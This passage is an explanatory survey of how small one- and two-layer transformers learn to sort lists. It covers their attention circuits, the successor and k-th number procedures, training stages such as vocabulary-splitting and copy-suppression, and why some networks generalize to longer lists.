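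The QK circuit scores one pair of tokens at a time and never compares two candidates with each other, so attention finds the minimum through the order of these scores. If the current number is 3 and the list still has 5, 7 and 12 to come, the entry for 5 is the highest of the three in the QK circuit's row for 3, followed by those for 7 and 12. Softmax gives the most attention to the available number with the highest entry, which here is 5. For this to work on every list, the entries in the row for 3 must decrease across all 47 numbers from 4 to 50, and every other number needs a similar row. The network therefore represents numerical order as a large table covering 1,275 pairs of a current number and a larger one.

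The QK circuit has a band of high values just above the diagonal and low values below it. Numbers the network has already output are never larger than the current one, so their scores are low.

Close candidates are harder to separate, as in the earlier example with 7 and 8. If scores fall by a constant $g$ per step, a number gets $e^{dg}$ times as much attention as one $d$ steps larger.

### How the heads divide the numbers

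In McDougall's network, one of the two heads handles values from roughly 28 to 37, and the second handles most of the rest. Someone who plotted only the second head's OV circuit might conclude that the network cannot copy a 30. The division between the heads develops during training, after the network has learned to sort.

One head is enough for sorting. When Einar and Jasmina Urdshals trained the same design with one head, it reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 100 training steps, with the same patterns in its QK and OV circuits. Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly had found the rule independently in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (January 2023). Their networks attended to numbers larger than the current one, with more weight on the closer ones. This pattern was clearest with a single head, and networks with more heads learned more complicated procedures.

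### Right answers from misplaced attention

When three numbers $x < y < z$ lie close together, the position holding $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$. A network that copied the most-attended number would skip $y$, but McDougall's network still predicts $y$. The best entry in the puzzle, by Vlad K, identified and explained this behaviour.

The entries next to the diagonal of the OV circuit explain this. Attending to a number raises that number's logit most, but also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones. Attention to $z$ therefore raises the logit of $y$, while attention to $y$ lowers the logit of $z$.

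A made-up example shows the size of the effect. The current number is 20 and the next two are 22 and 23. The head gives 40 per cent of its attention to 22 and 50 per cent to 23, and the other 10 per cent has a negligible effect. Full attention to a number adds 10 to its logit, adds 4 to the logit of the number just below it and subtracts 4 from the logit of the number just above it.

| Candidate output | Logit with copying only | Logit with the effect on neighbours |
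|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| 22 (correct) | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 |
| 23 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 |
| 24 | 0 | −0.5 × 4 = −2 |

With copying only, the network would give 23 a probability of 59 per cent and 22 a probability of 22 per cent. The effect on neighbours changes these to 6 per cent for 23 and 83 per cent for 22. With these values, 22 is more likely than 23 as long as 23 gets less than about 2.3 times as much attention as 22.

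The correction does no harm when 22 is missing from the list. If 23 then receives 90 per cent of the attention, its logit is 9 and that of 22 is only 3.6. The QK circuit gives low scores to everything at or below the current number, so misplaced attention usually falls on numbers that are too high. A downward correction therefore suits this task.

In 2026 Gatmiry and colleagues reported that two-layer networks that sort without using their second attention layer also sometimes predict correctly when the most-attended number is wrong. They suggest that attention picks out a small set of candidates and that the MLPs and the unembedding choose among them. McDougall's network has no MLPs, so the same kind of choice must be possible with linear steps after attention.

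Reading the QK circuit alone would therefore give a wrong prediction for some closely spaced lists.

### Large jumps

McDougall's network fails on lists with large jumps between neighbouring numbers. McDougall attributes this to the training data, which consisted of random selections of numbers and so rarely included such lists.

It is possible to calculate how rare they are. When $K$ different numbers come at random from a range of $N$, the chance that a given gap exceeds $g$ is

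$$P(\text{gap} > g) = \binom{N-g}{K} \Big/ \binom{N}{K}$$

For ten numbers between 0 and 50, the average gap is about 4.7. About one gap in 290 exceeds 20, and about one in 20,000 is 30 or more.

Suppose the current number is 3 and the next two are 40 and 43. During training, a list with a 3 in it almost always had another number well below 40. In the row for 3, the scores for large numbers only had to be lower than the scores for numbers close to 3, and their order hardly affected the loss. Training therefore did little to score 40 above 43, or even above the numbers already in the output.

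Urdshals and Urdshals measured this weakness in their own version of the network. They divided the parts of the QK circuits that do the sorting into nine regions. The five regions bordering the diagonal had mean losses between 0.022 and 0.039. The other four lie further away and matter only for large gaps. One was never used in the training data. The other three each accounted for less than half a per cent of the data and had mean losses between 0.30 and 0.62. A loss of 0.03 corresponds to a probability of 97 per cent for the correct number, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54 per cent. In two of the distant regions, the scores rose on average with distance, which is the wrong direction for sorting.

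Gatmiry and colleagues later tested the link with training data directly. They trained two-layer networks on lists of between 4 and 64 numbers, drawn from a range of 256, and tested each network on lists with a single large gap. Every network handled gaps up to a certain size and then failed abruptly. Networks trained on longer lists, which have smaller gaps on average, began to fail at smaller gaps. This supports McDougall's explanation, since the range of gaps a network can handle follows the gaps it trained on.

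### Qi and Zhong's three networks

Qi and Zhong used even smaller networks, with one layer, one head, no MLP and about 15,000 parameters. The residual stream has 56 dimensions, and the network adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Training took between 5,000 and 10,000 batches of 1,024 lists. On one A100 GPU, 5,000 batches took a little over three minutes.

Two of the three networks are causal, meaning they have the mask described earlier and output the sorted list one number at a time. The third is bidirectional, meaning every position can attend to the whole input. It outputs the entire sorted list in one pass, with no access to any earlier output.

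Qi and Zhong at first drew every number at random, but the resulting causal network did badly on lists with many repeated numbers, such as 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Near the middle of the output, it often produced a 0 where a 1 belonged, or the reverse. They therefore switched to harder lists, choosing a limited set of digits for each list and drawing all its numbers from that set.

| Network | Lists | Loss | Sorted correctly |
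|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, no repeats | Ten different numbers from 0 to 14 | 0.0006 | 100% |
| Bidirectional, with repeats | One to ten numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.0003 | 100% at first; two failures in a later search |
| Causal, with repeats | Ten numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.015 | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of harder lists |

The causal network without repeats uses the successor rule. Its QK circuit gives high scores to numbers larger than the current one, and these scores roughly decrease as the numbers get larger. The largest values in its OV circuit lie along the diagonal, so each number mainly raises its own logit. The position of a number in the unsorted list makes almost no difference.

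There are only 3,003 ways to choose ten numbers out of fifteen, so the network probably saw every possible sorted list during training. The regular pattern in its weights suggests that it learned a general rule, although it could in principle have memorised the lists.

The QK circuit departs from the rule at the largest gap. With five numbers missing out of fifteen, no gap can exceed 6, and only nine sorted lists have a gap that large. For a gap of 6, the current number attends more to itself than to the correct next number. The list with the highest loss, an ordering of 0, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, has such a gap. The network still sorts all nine lists, which Qi and Zhong say is because they were in the training data. McDougall's network has the same weakness, but here it does not cause an error.

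### Computing the k-th number directly

The bidirectional network cannot use the successor rule because it has no previous output to start from. Qi and Zhong found that it instead scores every possible output for every place in the sorted list. For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ and a place $k$, counted from zero, the score of the number $x$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x$$

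The output is the $x$ with the highest score. In the sum, each list member smaller than $x$ subtracts its distance from $x$, and the other members subtract nothing. The last term raises the score of larger values of $x$, by an amount that grows with $k$.

The scores for the list 3, 5, 5 are as follows.

| $x$ | Penalty | $f_0(x)$ | $f_1(x)$ | $f_2(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
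| 3 | 0 | **1.5** | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.5 | **5.5** | **10.5** |
| 6 | −5 | −2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 7 | −8 | −4.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

The highest scores are at 3, 5 and 5, so the formula outputs both fives, where the successor rule would lose one.

To see why the formula works in general, consider what happens when $x$ goes up by 1. The reward increases by $k + 0.5$. The penalty grows by 1 for every list member that is no larger than $x$. The change in the score is therefore

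$$f_k(x+1) - f_k(x) = k + 0.5 - (\text{number of } a_i \le x)$$

The score rises while at most $k$ members are less than or equal to $x$, and falls once there are more. It peaks at the smallest $x$ with at least $k+1$ members at or below it, which is the $k$-th number in the sorted list, counting from zero. The 0.5 prevents ties, and repeated numbers need no special treatment because each copy counts separately.

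Each part of the formula corresponds to something in the weights.

- The penalty comes from the OV circuit. For each number $d$, the effect of attending to $d$ is close to two straight lines that meet in a peak at $d$. This matches $\min(0, d - x)$ up to scaling, a constant shift and an added multiple of $x$.
- The sum comes from the QK circuit, which gives nearly equal attention to all the numbers from 0 to 8, whatever the current token is. Two copies of a number receive two shares of attention and so contribute twice.
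- The reward comes from the start token at the front of the input. Attending to it raises the logits of larger outputs. The attention it receives, relative to the numbers, rises in an almost straight line with the position $k$.

Attention produces a weighted average, whereas the formula contains a sum. Suppose each number has weight 1 and the start token has weight $k + 0.5$. In an idealised version of the network, the logit of $x$ is then

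$$\frac{f_k(x)}{n + k + 0.5}$$

The denominator is the same for every $x$, so the division does not change which output has the highest logit. This is why the same weights can sort lists of different lengths.

Qi and Zhong mention two exceptions. The number 9 gets less attention than the others, but leaving it out changes nothing because no possible output exceeds 9, so its penalty is always zero. At the first position in the sorted list, the network attends mainly to the smaller numbers, so it seems to find the minimum more directly there.

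The network also makes mistakes that the formula does not. After it had passed the first tests, Qi and Zhong generated a million more harder lists and found two failures:

- For 9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, it output 0, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9.
- For 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, it output a single 8 followed by nine 9s.

The formula gives the right answer for both lists, so it describes the network closely but not exactly. In the list with the 0, the ideal score at $k = 1$ is $0.5x$, which rises gently from 0 to 9. The seven copies of 9 multiply any unevenness in the OV curve for 9, which may be enough to move the peak to 5. Both lists contain only two different numbers, and Qi and Zhong thought more training on such lists would probably remove the errors.

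### Why the causal network struggled with repeats

The causal network with repeats had about fifty times the loss of the bidirectional network, even though the causal network's task looks easier. Its lists always have ten numbers, and it can use its previous outputs as well as the original list.

Two of the model's errors show the difficulty. Given five 1s and five 9s in mixed order, it output the 1s correctly but then produced an 8, followed by four 9s. Qi and Zhong regard this as a near miss because the logit of 9 was also high. Given six 8s and four 9s, it output seven 8s and three 9s, switching from 8 to 9 one step too late.

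The successor rule needs a count to handle repeats. If the last output was $t$ and $m$ places remain, the network should move on to the next larger number when the list contains at least $m$ numbers greater than $t$, and otherwise repeat $t$. In the list 3, 5, 5, two places remain after the network outputs 3, and two numbers are greater than 3, so the next output is 5. One place then remains and no number is greater than 5, so the network outputs 5 again. In a list of ten, a miscount of one is enough to make the network move on too early or too late.

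Qi and Zhong think, but are not certain, that this network mixes the counting version of the successor rule with the $k$-th number formula. For numbers from 0 to 4, its attention is spread fairly evenly, as the formula requires. For numbers from 5 to 9, it partly favours larger numbers over smaller ones, as in the successor rule. The successor pattern appears early in training, and the network then moves only part of the way towards even attention. They hypothesise that the successor rule is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat, and that the bidirectional network does better because it can use only the formula.

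To test this, they gave the causal network the same query vector whatever its previous output was, so that it could not use that output to direct its attention. The loss fell to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The OV circuit now showed the same peaked lines as in the bidirectional network, and the separator between the two halves played a similar role to the start token.

This is good evidence that access to the previous output made the network worse. It fits the idea that an easily learned rule kept the network from learning a better one, but it does not show exactly what the original network was computing. The comparison also involves very few networks, and the gap might vary between training runs.

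Changing the loss helped too. Qi and Zhong limited the penalty for individual predictions so that training favoured good results on all of them over near-certainty on each one. Accuracy rose to 99.5 per cent on random lists and 97.1 per cent on harder ones. With 300 entries in the residual stream instead of 56, accuracy had been about 99.9 per cent, and after the same change they found no more errors, though they could not rule out luck.

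### Resemblance to textbook sorts

Selection sort is the textbook algorithm closest to the successor rule, but the one-layer network scores all the numbers at once and does not swap any of them.

The $k$-th number formula has more in common with the bucket sort that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed for their one-layer networks in 2021. Both methods find the value at which the running count of list members reaches the required place, and both rely on nearly even attention. Unlike sorting by rank, the formula makes a separate count for each possible output, and it never uses the stored ranks that a researcher might look for.

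Neither procedure resembles bubble sort or insertion sort, because the network never holds a partly sorted list that it improves by moving numbers. Neither procedure splits the list, as merge sort and quicksort do, or builds a tree, as heapsort does. A textbook sort also works on any values that a program can compare, whereas these networks have separate learned weights for each number in their vocabulary and could not be expected to place a number that was absent from their training data.

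The two procedures also differ in how far an error spreads. With the successor rule, each output determines the next one, so a network that skips from 3 to 7 never outputs the 5. The formula computes each place independently. When the bidirectional network wrongly put a 5 in second place, the six 9s after it were still correct.

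## How does the sorting mechanism form during training?

A one-layer network learns to sort within about a hundred training steps, but its attention heads keep changing for thousands more. In January 2025 Urdshals and Urdshals described these changes in their version of McDougall's two-head network, which sorts ten different numbers between 0 and 50. They also trained the same design on other kinds of lists and found that the spacing of the numbers affects what each head learns to do.

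The network trains on a fixed set of 150,000 lists, in batches of 512. This set is a tiny fraction of the possible lists, but the loss is the same on new lists as on the training lists, so the network has probably learned a general rule. Training uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size.

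### Two measures of complexity

Besides the loss, Urdshals and Urdshals tracked two measures of how complex the network's solution is. The simpler one, the circuit rank, is the sum of the ranks of all the OV and QK circuits. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns you can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each circuit passes through a head with 48 dimensions, so its rank can't exceed 48. An untrained network with two heads has four circuits and starts at 4 × 48 = 192.

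A low rank does not guarantee a useful solution. In a network without layer normalisation, the circuit rank dropped sharply within the first few hundred steps, when the network sorted only 20 per cent of lists correctly.

The other measure, the local learning coefficient, depends on how far the weights can move before the loss rises. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears, this volume shrinks as

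$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

when $\epsilon$ approaches zero, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient.

In a model with two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ fill a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and halving $\epsilon$ halves the area. If the loss is instead $w_1^2 w_2^4$, then $\lambda = 1/4$, and halving $\epsilon$ shrinks the area by only 16 per cent. More settings work almost equally well, so specifying a good one takes less information, and the solution counts as simpler. Informally, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when $\epsilon$ halves.

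Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with thousands of weights. The estimate comes from taking small random steps around the trained weights $w^*$ and recording how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\,\big(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at } w^*\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. Urdshals and Urdshals use 512, so an average rise of 0.5 gives an estimate of about 41.

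Lau and colleagues checked such estimates against known values in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true value for a transformer is unknown, and they recommend comparing networks that differ in only one respect. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) later added an independent check on larger models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They found that in the Pythia family of language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, models with higher coefficients were harder to compress. The direction of a change is still more trustworthy than any single value, because the coefficient's definition assumes a network at a minimum of the loss, which a network in training never quite reaches.

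### From overlapping heads to separate ranges

On ordinary lists, where the average gap is about 4.7, the two-head network goes through three stages.

| Stage | Loss | Local learning coefficient | Circuit rank | OV circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning, about 100 steps | Falls steeply | Rises steeply | Constant | Diagonals begin to form |
| Overlapping heads | Roughly level | Roughly level | Constant | Both heads copy, over ranges that partly overlap |
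| Vocabulary-splitting | Falls further | Falls moderately, then levels off | Falls | Each head copies its own ranges |

During vocabulary-splitting, the attention heads stop overlapping and divide the vocabulary into contiguous blocks, each handled by one head. The QK circuits change to match. Across three training runs with different random initializations, the number of blocks varied by at most one.

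The boundaries between the stages are partly a matter of judgement. Urdshals and Urdshals looked for changes in the slope of a measure together with visible changes in plots of the circuits. They note that if they had placed boundaries only at the peaks and troughs of the measures, the overlapping stage would not have counted as a separate stage, but vocabulary-splitting would still have appeared.

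A network with one head also becomes slightly simpler after it has learned to sort, as its circuit rank falls and regular stripes form beside the OV diagonal. Some of the simplification in the two-head network may therefore be unrelated to splitting the numbers between heads.

### Why close numbers call for narrow ranges

Urdshals and Urdshals propose that the width of the blocks depends on how precisely a head has to separate neighbouring candidates. Suppose the current number is 10 and the next two in the sorted list are 12 and 15. One head handles all three and copies 12 and 15 equally strongly, so the output depends on which of them gets more attention. If attention scores fall by $g$ for each increase of 1 in the number, 12 gets $e^{3g}$ times as much attention as 15. For 12 to receive 95 per cent of the attention the two share, the ratio must be 19, so $g$ must be about 1.

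If a 13 replaces the 15, the two candidates are only one step apart, and reaching the same 95 per cent requires a $g$ of about 2.9.

The size of the weights limits how far the scores can fall across a row of the QK circuit. If the highest and lowest scores can differ by at most 30, a slope of 1 can cover about 30 numbers, but a slope of 2.9 can cover only about 10. A head that has to separate closer numbers needs a steeper slope, so it can keep its scores in order only over a narrower range. That range is enough when the numbers are divided into more blocks, because each head needs precise scores only within its own blocks.

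To test the idea, Urdshals and Urdshals measured the average slope, relative to the overall size of the circuits' entries, in networks trained on different lists. The slope was almost inversely proportional to the mean gap. Their product stayed close to 0.5 while the mean gap varied roughly ninefold. As expected, lists of 20 numbers, with a mean gap of 2.5, led to more and narrower blocks, and a range of about 200 numbers led to wider ones. With the larger range, though, one head later went back to copying every number.

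The product is nearly constant, which is more regular than one might expect from a calculation that treats all gaps in a dataset as equal to the mean and assumes that scores fall in a straight line. The evidence is still a correlation, because Urdshals and Urdshals did not change the slopes in a trained network to see whether it sorted close numbers better or worse.

### A head that subtracts

With many of the wide-gap lists removed, so that the mean gap is about 2.2, the network still learns to sort at first and splits the numbers as before, but into more blocks than usual. The blocks belonging to one head then keep shrinking. As they shrink, the local learning coefficient falls and the loss on ordinary lists rises.

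When the blocks can't shrink any further, the diagonal of one head's OV circuit turns negative for all numbers, and the other head takes over copying every number. Both heads now attend to mostly the same numbers. The copying head raises the logit of a number it attends to, while the head with the negative diagonal lowers it by a smaller amount. Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy-suppression.

A network that had split the numbers switched to copy-suppression when its training continued on closely spaced lists. The change seems hard to undo, since training a copy-suppressing network on ordinary lists did not produce splitting. One possible reason is that a head's blocks can shrink gradually to nothing, while a head that subtracts everywhere has no equally smooth way back to splitting.

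They also suggest that copy-suppression has a much lower local learning coefficient, and so lies in a broad basin that is difficult to leave. This comparison is less reliable because the coefficient depends on the data used to compute it, and they computed it for each network on its own kind of list. Closely spaced lists may just be easier to sort. The copy-suppressing network also had a considerably higher loss on ordinary lists, so it was not better at sorting in general despite its lower coefficient.

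Copy-suppression can also appear on ordinary lists if the network has more attention heads than it needs. In a network with three heads, two split most of the numbers between them, and the third began copy-suppression after about 5,900 steps.

### What the gaps in the training lists determine

The outcome depends on more than the mean gap, so Urdshals and Urdshals also varied the spread of the gaps. In one series they allowed only gaps between 2 and a maximum, which they raised step by step. The mean soon leveled off near 5, while the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) kept growing.

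| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance | Result with two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps from 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | One working head |
| Gaps from 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy-suppression |
| Gaps from 2 to 19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| Gaps from 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Wide-gap lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One working head |
| Fewer wide-gap lists removed | 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy-suppression |
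| Fewer still removed | 2.7 | 3.9 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Ordinary lists of 23 numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | One working head |
| Ordinary lists of 22 numbers | 2.3 | 2.6 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Ordinary lists of 10 numbers | 4.7 | 14.7 | Vocabulary-splitting |

When the mean is similar, increasing the variance moves the network from one working head to copy-suppression and then to vocabulary-splitting. With "one working head", the weaker head's circuits are orders of magnitude smaller than the other's.

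Urdshals and Urdshals explain the order through weight decay. Lists with similar gaps are easy to sort, so a second head adds little and weight decay shrinks it. A head can handle a block of numbers only if its weights are large enough to outweigh the other head there. With smaller weights, it can still make a small correction across the whole range, as a copy-suppressing head does. On the easiest lists, the second head shrinks almost to nothing. The relative size of the weaker head's weights cleanly separates the three outcomes, as this explanation requires. But they did not vary the strength of weight decay, which would have tested the explanation directly.

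The exact thresholds are not very reliable. A variance of 10.5 gives one result and 10.8 another, and on some datasets the result changed with the random start. For those datasets, the table shows the most common result. Mean and variance also don't fully describe a dataset. Training on lists of 23 numbers leaves one working head, while training on one of the sets with wide-gap lists removed produces copy-suppression, even though the two datasets have almost the same mean and variance. They differ in list length and possibly in the shape of the distribution.

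Errors in the training data can also change the mechanism that forms. In one run, Urdshals and Urdshals swapped some neighbouring numbers in the sorted half of each list, more often when the numbers were close in value. The network still learned to sort, but its heads did not divide the numbers among themselves, and the local learning coefficient never fell.

### The head of the same name in GPT-2

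The term copy-suppression comes from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023). *Copy Suppression* studies an attention head near the end of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text remained.

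The subtracting head in the sorting network and the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 both lower the logits of tokens they attend to, but they receive different inputs. The GPT-2 head comes after the heads that copy, and it attends to a token because the model is already predicting it. In the sorting network, both heads are in the same layer and read the same residual stream, so the subtracting head cannot read the copying head's output. GPT-2 also has MLPs, one of which helps prepare the inputs to its copy-suppressing head.

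This difference matters for self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates for an ablated part. Ablating the copying heads in GPT-2 leaves its copy-suppressing heads with less to suppress, so their effect shrinks. This accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in one task that McDougall and colleagues studied. The subtracting head in the sorting network cannot compensate in this way, because its output does not depend on the other head.

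The two heads also have opposite effects on confidence. The GPT-2 head spreads probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, whereas ablating the subtracting head in the sorting network makes predictions less certain, so that head normally makes them more certain.

It is not obvious how subtraction can increase confidence. Suppose the copying head gives the correct number a logit of 8 and its closest rival a logit of 2. If the other head attended in the same proportions and subtracted a fifth as much, the logits would become 6.4 and 1.6, and the lead would shrink from 6 to 4.8. The gain in confidence probably comes from small differences between the heads, perhaps in their attention or in how they affect the logits of neighbouring numbers.

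Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that copy-suppression has the same general role in GPT-2 and the sorting network, which is to adjust confidence to match accuracy. GPT-2 is often wrong and benefits from less confidence, whereas a network that sorts every list correctly benefits from more. However, if a network is always right, its loss can only fall if the correct answers become more probable, so any useful part of it would raise confidence, whether or not that part had anything in common with the head in GPT-2. The evidence for a shared function is therefore weak, although the circuits are clearly similar.

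### Whether training favours simpler solutions

Urdshals and Urdshals see vocabulary-splitting as an example of neural networks' natural preference for simpler solutions. Weight decay could be responsible instead, so they trained the two-head network without it. The local learning coefficient still fell sharply between about 2,000 and 10,000 steps, while the heads divided the numbers between them. But the circuits were noisier, the division was clear mainly for numbers below 20, and the circuit rank did not fall. This network also had the lowest loss of any they trained, so weight decay had been making the sorting slightly worse.

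Splitting therefore doesn't depend on weight decay, but other parts of the training procedure can also favour simplicity. Lau and colleagues found that training an image-recognition network with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum (carrying over part of the previous weight changes) lowered the local learning coefficient. The sorting network without weight decay was still trained in small batches with an optimiser that uses momentum, so its training may still have favoured a simpler solution.

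Another difficulty is that the loss on the training distribution fell during the split. The lower loss could explain why the network moved to a simpler solution, without any separate preference for simplicity. A cleaner test would compare two solutions with the same loss.

A theory of how loss and complexity trade off does not fully explain the sequence either. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied transformers that predict a number from examples of a linear rule. With a moderate variety of rules in the training data, the networks first learned a general method and later replaced it with a more accurate one, specialised to the rules they had trained on. Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution is the one with the lowest value of

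$$n \times \text{loss} + \lambda \log n$$

As the number of examples $n$ grows, the loss matters more relative to the complexity $\lambda$, so a more complex solution with a lower loss can replace a simpler one that was favored early on.

In the sorting network, splitting has both a lower loss and a lower complexity than overlapping heads, so the formula would favour it at every value of $n$ and training should go straight to it. But the network goes through the overlapping stage first, so something else must affect the order, perhaps which arrangement is easier to reach from random weights. Carroll and colleagues say that the basic form of their account does not cover changes that reduce complexity.

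Heads with overlapping ranges are not always a more complex arrangement than heads that divide the numbers between them. A network with four heads at first divided the numbers, but around step 150,000 one head expanded to copy the whole range while two others made small adjustments. The local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity, fell slightly during this change. Gatmiry and colleagues found that the initial weights of two-layer sorting networks can also influence whether training ends at the simpler of two solutions.

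## Do networks that sort equally well use the same procedure?

Qi and Zhong's small networks sorted in two ways, but they also differed in what they could attend to and in the lists they trained on. In October 2026, Gatmiry and colleagues kept the task, the architecture and the order of the training data the same and changed only the random starting weights. The trained networks still fell into two classes, which performed equally well on lists of the training length but very differently on longer ones.

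### Two classes of network

Each network has two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP. The input has no position markers, because a network that relies on absolute positions cannot handle positions that were absent from training. One layer is enough for this task, so a trained network may or may not use the second.

Every network in the comparison sorts lists of 16 numbers perfectly, but ablating the second attention layer separates the two groups mentioned earlier. Gatmiry and colleagues call a network single-stage if it still sorts without that layer and two-stage if it doesn't. Single-stage networks make mistakes on longer lists, while two-stage networks sort almost perfectly up to the longest possible list, which contains every number in the vocabulary. Staying correct on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization.

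Both classes follow the successor rule but find the next number differently. The paper's title refers to two algorithms, but they could also be considered two implementations of one algorithm, depending on how finely one describes the steps.

Different weights alone do not show that two networks use different procedures. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers to predict a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Their weights had almost nothing in common, yet each network contained a three-dimensional subspace of activations that was both necessary and sufficient for the task, and the three subspaces carried nearly the same information. The two classes of sorting network differ in more than their weights. One class needs a layer that the other can do without, and the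 two classes fail on different lists.

### Why consecutive numbers are hard

Even at the training length, a single-stage network cannot reliably sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, such as the numbers from 41 to 56, whereas a two-stage network can. Random testing does not reveal this weakness, because only about one in 8 × 10¹⁷ random selections of 16 numbers out of 128 is such a run. For the same reason, such a run almost certainly never appears in training.

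Longer lists are closer to being runs. With $K$ different numbers from a range of $N$, the average gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$, and the gap formula given earlier implies that a share $K/N$ of gaps equal 1.

| Numbers in the list (out of 128) | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 12.5% |
| 32 | 3.9 | 25% |
| 64 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 128 | 1.0 | 100% |

A typical training list therefore has about two gaps of 1. Training lists don't contain long runs of consecutive integers, which are much harder for an attention head than one close pair. Suppose that attention scores fall by 0.5 for each unit above the current number, and that many larger numbers remain, spaced $d$ apart. The correct next number then receives a share $1 - e^{-0.5d}$ of the attention that goes to these numbers. This share is 98 per cent at the average training gap of 7.6, 63 per cent at a spacing of 2, and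 39 per cent for consecutive integers, with the rest spread over several wrong candidates.

Gatmiry and colleagues measured the weakness in the same networks they tested on large gaps. They inserted runs of consecutive integers into the test lists and scored only the predictions inside each run. Two-stage networks trained on lists of 12 or more numbers made no mistakes on runs of any length. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 got 89 per cent of the predictions right when the whole list was one run. If the errors were independent, only about 3 per cent of such lists would be fully sorted.

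Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 sorted even fully consecutive lists, so the weakness is not inherent to the single-stage solution. Training with smaller gaps can remove it, but the networks then fail on large jumps, as described earlier. A second stage does not guarantee perfect generalization either. Every two-stage network trained on lists of 16 or more generalized essentially perfectly, but with shorter training lists the results varied and none was perfect.

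### How the layers divide the gaps

Gatmiry and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why two-stage networks succeed. One is that the layers specialise by gap size, with the first layer mostly handling cases where the next number is close and the second having a larger role when that number is further away.

The attention patterns fit this idea. As the gap grows, the first layer attends less to the unsorted list and more to SEP and to numbers already in the output, none of which can be the next number. The earlier finding that most two-stage networks can still handle a gap of 1 without their second attention layer also fits. A minority cannot, so two-stage networks don't all divide the work between their layers in the same way.

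The division also depends on the current number. In one test without the second attention layer, predictions across a gap of 1 were close to chance for small current numbers, improved steeply around 150 and were nearly perfect above 250. Across a gap of 10, accuracy never rose much above 70 per cent, and across a gap of 50 it stayed near zero.

The hijacking experiment described earlier provides stronger evidence. It showed that the first layer's direct route to the output loses influence as the gap grows, while the second layer still controls the output. To isolate the direct route, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number but gave the second attention layer its usual input. On lists of 32 numbers from a range of 512, the direct route had lost much of its influence at a gap of 10 and nearly all of it at 20.

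None of these tests used longer lists, but one comparison did. Two-stage networks trained on lists of only four numbers varied widely in how well they generalized to longer lists. Those whose first layer attended more to the list at a gap of 1 did better on lists of 256, with a correlation of 0.77. This would be expected if a first layer specialized in small gaps helps with long lists, although some third property of the networks could explain both.

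### An upper bound from the first layer

The second explanation is for intermediate gaps. At average gap sizes, the second attention layer of a two-stage network attends most to the correct next number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the first layer. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer does better because the first gives it an upper bound on the answer.

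Suppose the current number is 250 and the list also contains 262, 275 and 310. The first layer attends to 275, which is the wrong answer but still a useful bound. Because 275 is in the list and larger than 250, the next number cannot be larger than 275. The second layer then only has to search between 250 and 275, where it finds 262.

To look for such a bound in the weights, Gatmiry and colleagues used the four-token form of the second layer's attention score mentioned earlier:

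$$s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x)^\top k(t, y)$$

Here $z$ is the current number, $t$ is a candidate for the next one, and $x$ and $y$ are the numbers that the first layer attended to from $z$ and $t$, respectively. The score depended strongly on $x$ but hardly on $y$, and it was high when $t$ was between $z$ and $x$.

They then set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer's favoured candidate usually lay between 250 and the forced number. It rose with the forced number but levelled off at about 300. When they split the first layer's attention equally among two, three or four numbers, the second layer mostly followed the smallest, which is the tightest bound.

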